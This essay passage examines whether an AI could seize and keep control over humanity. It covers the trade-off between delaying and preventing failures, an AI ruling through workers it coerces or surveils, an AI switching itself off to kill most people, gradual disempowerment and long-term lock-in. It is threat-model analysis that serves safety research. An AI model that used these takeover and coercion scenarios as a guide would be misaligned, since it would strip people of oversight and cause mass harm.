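The argument depends on how likely a safety measure is to prevent a failure rather than only delay it. If the damage from a failure doubles every year, starting at 1 unit today, a failure after two years does 4 units of damage and a failure after five years does 32. A safety measure that only delays the failure from year two to year five therefore makes it eight times worse. If the measure might also prevent the failure for good, it lowers the expected damage when the chance of prevention is above 87.5%, because a 12.5% chance of 32 units of damage is an expected 4 units.

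Optimists reject the first premise and hope for prevention of this kind. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows, and that it always depends on fallible people and devices. They compare near-perfect safety to hitting an ever smaller bullseye, while a powerful system can do damage without aiming. Even if AI helped with safety, a disaster could still happen during a brief period when the danger was ahead. These are good reasons to think prevention will be difficult, but they don't make failure certain. If extinction is the worst outcome, the damage also can't keep doubling forever. Once AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, delaying the disaster further gives people more years of life without making it any worse. Cappelen and colleagues suggest, however, that endless enslavement or torture could be worse than extinction.

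Another reply is that people could limit the damage when a failure comes, as a net under the climber would. In the example above, this would have to cut the damage by more than a factor of eight to make up for the delay. Cappelen and colleagues answer that undoing harm is often harder than preventing it, and that nobody can bring back the dead. They concede that some measures both help prevent failures and limit the damage. Handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, because they would make the climb easier and give the climber something to grab as she fell.

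Other critics object to judging a safety measure by the first failure alone. If a terrorist is going to destroy a village, a town and a city, and we can save only the village, we should save it, even though the first attack will then be the larger one on the town. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but doubt that AI disasters are as certain or as separate as these attacks. Destroying the village, for example, might lead the town to protect itself. Critics could also say that a worse first failure would teach people more. The reply is that safety measures would make each later failure worse too, for the same reason they worsen the first.

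The OpenAI incident is a reason to doubt that learning lessons requires so much harm. It killed nobody, yet OpenAI improved its monitoring and Amodei cited the incident as a reason to slow down. Monitoring can reveal small failures without making AI more powerful, so the third premise may be false for safety measures like this.

That premise also assumes that AI keeps getting more powerful. If safety measures also limited AI's power in the meantime, they would not make an eventual accident more damaging. Amodei's slowdown would partly achieve this, since AI would still progress, but more slowly. Cappelen and colleagues themselves say their argument might support policies such as bans on certain kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware.

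## Whether people could lose control and stay alive

An AI that took control without killing many people would still have repair crews. Premise 4 would then be false, and the machines' fragility would not limit how long the AI stayed in charge.

Whether this would threaten humanity as a whole depends on how much control people lost and whether they could get it back. Sienicki and Sienicki consider humanity permanently disempowered only if it loses both meaningful influence over its long-term future and every realistic means of restoring that influence. By this definition, people could rely on AI and even let it make decisions without being permanently disempowered, as long as they could still overrule or replace it.

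Ajeya Cotra, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, calls it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on humans for important physical tasks. She thinks an AI would have to be self-sufficient before it killed everyone, but not before it took control, so developers shouldn't wait for signs of self-sufficiency before working on safety.

### Why people might keep the machines running

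People might maintain the machines simply because they benefit from them. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, the biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026) imagines a fairly dim AI that plans to make humans its servants. It would persuade them that the idea was theirs and that the AI was serving them. It would have them build power stations and chip factories, dig up rare earths because the work is too messy for robots, carry phones everywhere and put AI in charge of their weapons. Stock's joke is that people already do all this. He concludes that an AI would have little reason to get rid of helpers who are willing and need little from it, especially as it would be better off in space than on a wet planet.

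The joke shows that people will work very hard for AI without being forced. It doesn't show that they have lost control, because a company that builds a data centre for profit can also close it. Being useful also protects people only for as long as it lasts. Later in the same extract, Stock imagines that people have spent a century training robots to do everything humans do, after which the AI no longer needs people.

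An AI could also take control out of concern for people. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes how a single AI that had to protect human welfare might find it rational to take decisions away from humans, even without a hostile goal or pressure from a competitor. The paper compares the result to a form of government Alexis de Tocqueville feared in the nineteenth century, "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild", which would keep its citizens in permanent childhood. People living under such an AI might have few complaints and no wish to stop repairing it.

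Coercion is a second possibility, and it gets easier as the number of essential workers falls. Suppose an AI has $10 billion a year to spend on keeping workers loyal. That comes to about $330 each for 30 million workers, but $1 million each for 10,000, and the AI could also guard or threaten that smaller group individually. This is why Cotra worries about the stage when AI needs only a few thousand people.

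The third possibility is that people could no longer live without the machines. They might dislike the AI and have the means to stop it, but stopping it would kill too many of them.

### Who would suffer first if the power went off

Suppose an AI balances supply and demand on a national grid, while people maintain the lines and power stations. Either side can cause a blackout, the AI if it stops balancing the grid and the workers if they walk out.

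People who depend on electrical equipment at home, such as ventilators, would suffer first, because the batteries may last only hours. In winter, people in electrically heated houses would soon be in danger too. Texas officials attributed 246 deaths to the storm of February 2021, most of them from cold. Many places would lose running water once their storage tanks drained. Hospitals usually have generators, but the generators would need more fuel within days.

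The AI's data centres also have fuel for one to a few days, so they would probably still be running when the first patients died. When the fuel ran out, the AI would lose much less than the patients, because its weights would survive on a switched-off drive and somebody could restart it. But it would control nothing while it was off, and it couldn't make anyone restart it. An AI that wanted to stay in control would therefore have good reason to avoid a blackout.

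Workers could avoid most of this harm if they could disconnect the data centres and leave everyone else's power on. That depends on whether anyone can still run the grid without the AI. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine by opening circuit breakers remotely. Staff restored the supply within about six hours, largely by driving to substations and closing the breakers by hand. A utility could not have done this if it had dismissed those staff or installed equipment that only software could operate. Keeping manual controls and trained staff costs money every year, and a utility that gets rid of them saves money immediately.

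Stock imagines an extreme case of the trap, in which an AI turns itself off after the century of growing dependence. Transport, water, heating and communication stop everywhere, and nobody knows why. He guesses that 95% of people would die within months. The AI then restarts, finds its machines almost undamaged, and hunts down the survivors.

Stock doesn't think this is likely, and the 95% is a guess. Killing 95% of today's population would leave about 410 million people alive, many of whom would have good reason to break into the idle data centres for batteries and cable. The AI would also need a way to restart a dead grid after months or years. But in his story people are less able than the machines to survive an interruption, which reverses the argument from fragility.

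### What workers could demand

The best answer to all this is that people have bargaining power when others depend on them. Borretti's essay *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* describes how this works between people today. Factory workers can sabotage machines, lorry drivers can stop the economy, police can stand back while a protest brings down a government, and soldiers can mutiny. People can veto the political order by withdrawing their work, however rich or well armed their ruler is.

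Fragile machines would strengthen that veto. By Una's estimates, many coal plants would stop within 18 hours if their staff left, so a strike there would work almost at once. A strike by chip workers would take longer to work. At the harsh 9% failure rate used earlier, the AI would lose only 9% of its fleet in a year without new chips, though the fleet would also stop growing.

Skilled workers could sabotage chip production without walking out. Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps, and a small error at one of them can ruin the whole batch. An AI that relied on technicians because it lacked their tacit knowledge would find it hard to tell sabotage from bad luck.

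An AI ruler that needed tens of millions of workers would have to look after many more people than that, including the farmers and doctors who keep the workers alive and the people who raise and teach their replacements. It could not poison the air or let farming collapse without harming itself. Workers might use the AI's dependence on them to demand much more than survival, including the right to inspect its software and to keep a switch that turned it off. If they could win that much, they would no longer be disempowered.

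The difficulty is organising a large enough strike. Suppose the AI can find and punish 1,000 strikers. If 2 million people strike, each has a one in 2,000 chance of being punished, and the threat hardly matters. If 2,000 strike, the chance is one in two. Almost everyone might be willing to join a large strike and nobody a small one, but large strikes usually start small. An AI that could read most private messages might find the organisers before 2,000 people had joined.

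### Human rulers who needed their subjects' work

In the autumn of 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike against the Shah. By the end of the year they had cut production from nearly 6 million barrels a day to less than 1 million, which deprived the government of most of its income. The Shah left the country in January 1979, and in February the well-armed military that had protected his government declared that it would stay neutral.

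Slavery in what became the United States lasted nearly 250 years. By 1860 there were almost 4 million enslaved people, and the South's cotton economy could not have operated without them. They remained enslaved even though their owners depended on them and they resisted in many ways. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, enslaved people made up about nine-tenths of the population. They rose up in 1791 and founded the independent state of Haiti in 1804, but for generations before that, planters had worked people to death and bought others to replace them.

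These cases show that rulers can depend completely on people's labour for centuries and still deny them any say in their lives. They also show that a ruler who needs workers can kill a great many of them and remain in power if there are plenty of replacements. Skill does not reliably protect people either. The Soviet engineer Andrei Tupolev designed a successful bomber while he was a prisoner.

The comparison with human rulers is a much weaker guide to how an AI's rule would end. Human rulers needed other people to enforce their orders, and many lost power when those enforcers changed sides. An AI with armed drones and automated surveillance might be able to do without human police long before it could do without human electricians. It also wouldn't grow old, whereas a dictator's death often gives opponents a chance. On the other hand, an AI would depend on industry that needs constant, careful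 work in thousands of places, and neglect could cut off a region's electricity within a day. Slaveholders ran farms, which were less vulnerable to neglect. No human regime has combined such strong means of control with such delicate machinery, so we can't tell from history which would matter more.

### How institutions could stop needing people

People could also lose their bargaining power without any AI seizing control. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this gradual disempowerment. They argued that economies, states and cultures have served human interests fairly well, in part because they could not function without people. A government that wants taxes and soldiers has a reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy and reasonably content, and a company needs staff and customers. If AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for people in nearly every role, those reasons will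 weaken.

A government that depends less on taxes from people's work can more easily ignore a strike. In rich countries, roughly half of government revenue comes from personal income taxes and social security contributions. Suppose a government collects 100 units, 50 of them from people's work, and a general strike halves the amount of work done. The government loses 25 units, a quarter of its income. If AI has already reduced the part that comes from work to 10 of the 100 units, the same strike costs the government only 5.

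*The Intelligence Curse* makes a similar comparison with countries that live on natural resources instead of taxing labour. Many oil-rich governments have invested little in their people. Norway is an exception, perhaps because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. This suggests that good institutions can survive the loss of the incentive to invest in people if they are strong enough beforehand.

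*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) reports that Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of control to happen in the economy, culture and politics together. People would lose jobs and economic decisions to AI. AI-made material would come to dominate culture and might exploit people's psychological weaknesses. The state would become an efficient bureaucracy run by AI, in which democratic participation would no longer have much effect. Each change can make the others easier. For instance, a company that grows rich from automation can lobby for favourable laws, and people who spend their days talking to AI may see nothing wrong with those laws.

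In Sienicki and Sienicki's formula, r stood for this kind of route, where the outcome is permanent and no disaster comes before it. At every stage, somebody pays for the machines' electricity and repairs because the machines are profitable, so the fragility of the hardware only adds to the running costs.

The most detailed objections come from Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Davidson agrees that people may stop earning wages, but argues that the income from machines would go to their human owners, who could have AI invest it for them. Even if AIs somehow earned their own money, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people. As long as humans have most of the money, they will decide which films, ideas and services succeed.

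Davidson therefore expects a small number of people to end up with power, rather than humanity as a whole losing it. He finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would lose control unless their AI was misaligned. They could ask a truthful AI where events were heading, and there are few enough of them to make a deal. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. A gradual problem would also give people time to understand it and respond. And he doesn't think handing decisions to AI is always a loss, because a well-aligned AI might carry out people's wishes better than they could themselves.

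Defenders of the hypothesis reply that ownership is worth only as much as the state's willingness to enforce it. Someone who loses their savings but can still work won't starve, while someone who lives entirely on investments might. They also doubt that people who keep formal power will keep actual control. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King doesn't decide how much tax it collects or how the money is spent.

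The example of the English kings supports the argument less than it seems to, because they lost their powers in open conflict rather than gradually and quietly. Parliament's army defeated Charles I, who was beheaded in 1649, and James II fled an invasion in 1688. If people give up power only after that kind of struggle, there should be plenty of warning. The objection about concentrated power also offers little comfort to most people. If a few hundred owners of AI ruled everyone else, humanity would technically still control its future, but nearly everyone would be excluded from that control.

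Jedlička objects that the hypothesis leaves out politics. In the hypothesis, feedback loops all push in the same direction, so society slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition. But people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, and a trend can stall or reverse. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. This is a strong objection to treating disempowerment as the natural result of current trends. It doesn't show that the opposition would win, and Jedlička expects the conflict to be very disruptive, perhaps before the most advanced AI arrives.

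Some writers expect elections to keep people in control. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper that proposes a kind of company for AI agents, says that humans will keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. They may well keep the legal right, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that elected politicians would come to depend on AI to draft, explain and carry out laws, so that voting would have less and less effect.

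### Degrees of irreversibility

"Permanent" is a strong word, and many kinds of lost control would fall short of it. It helps to separate three degrees.

A loss of control may be hard to undo. If a country let AI run its power grid for twenty years, it might need five years to train new operators and install manual controls. That would be expensive and unpleasant, but people could decide to do it.

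A loss of control is more serious if people can undo it only with the AI's consent. For example, the AI might control the weapons and watch for any attempt to replace it, but still be able to hand power back. Some AIs might agree to do so, particularly if their goals included human freedom, but nobody could force them to.

At the third degree, nobody could restore control, not even the AI. The clearest case is the death of every human. Another would be a change in people over many generations that left nobody able or willing to govern.

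Under Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, the first degree is not permanent disempowerment, the second is only if people have no realistic way out, and the third plainly is. A 2% chance each year of regaining control gives people an 87% chance of doing so within a century, while a 0.01% yearly chance gives them only a 1% chance.

Fragile machines matter most at the second degree of lost control, where regaining control seems to depend entirely on the AI's consent. The AI's chips would wear out even if it refused. If it still needed people for repairs, they might regain control by waiting for a breakdown or causing one. So people may be able to end some of these arrangements without the AI's consent, but only by doing great harm, first to those who most need the electricity.

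### Whether an AI could rule for a million years

Writers who worry about the far future use "lock-in" for outcomes that last. *What is lock-in?* collects several definitions. Under a broad one, a feature of the world is locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. A narrower one, from the physicist Jess Riedel, requires a single decision-maker at the top of the world order whose values never change. Gradual disempowerment could meet the broad definition but not Riedel's, since humans might stay powerless while many AIs competed with one another.

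Most attempts to fix the future have failed because founders die, their successors want different things and rivals eventually defeat them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, could remove these obstacles. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. A computer can store a detailed set of goals exactly, and error correction can keep the record exact.
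2. Developers could build AI that understands those goals and pursues them competently. Unlike human officials, it would not age or retire.
3. If some of the working AIs began to drift from the goals, the institution could compare them with the stored originals and replace them.
4. An institution with enough economic and military power could defend itself against rivals, rebellions and natural disasters.

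They conclude that technology would allow such an institution to pursue almost any set of goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They don't say that anyone will build the institution, or that its goals would be bad. It might preserve human freedom as faithfully as it could preserve a tyranny.

The argument fails if any of its steps fails. The second step requires developers to give an AI the goals they intend, which they can't yet do reliably. Even if they fail, lock-in might still happen, because a misaligned AI could preserve its own goals by the same method. The third step works only if the checkers don't share the fault they are looking for, and copies of one model might share it. The fourth requires one institution, or a firm alliance, to dominate the world. If several powers of similar strength kept competing, each might have to change its goals or methods to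 keep up. Lock-in would also end early if the goals themselves allowed for revision.

To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution must keep its annual risk of collapse to about one in 1.4 million or less. That limit covers all causes combined, including war, software faults, shortages of materials and dangers nobody has thought of.

Dependence on human labour would make this level of reliability almost impossible. Suppose an AI rules people whose work it needs, and each generation has just a 1% chance of overthrowing it. The AI would have an even chance of surviving 69 generations, or about 1,700 years. That is far short of a million years, but it is longer than any human empire has lasted, and about seventy generations would live without control of their future. People would also keep their 1% chance only while the AI needed their work. If it built its own machine industry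 during those centuries, later generations could no longer threaten it by refusing to work.
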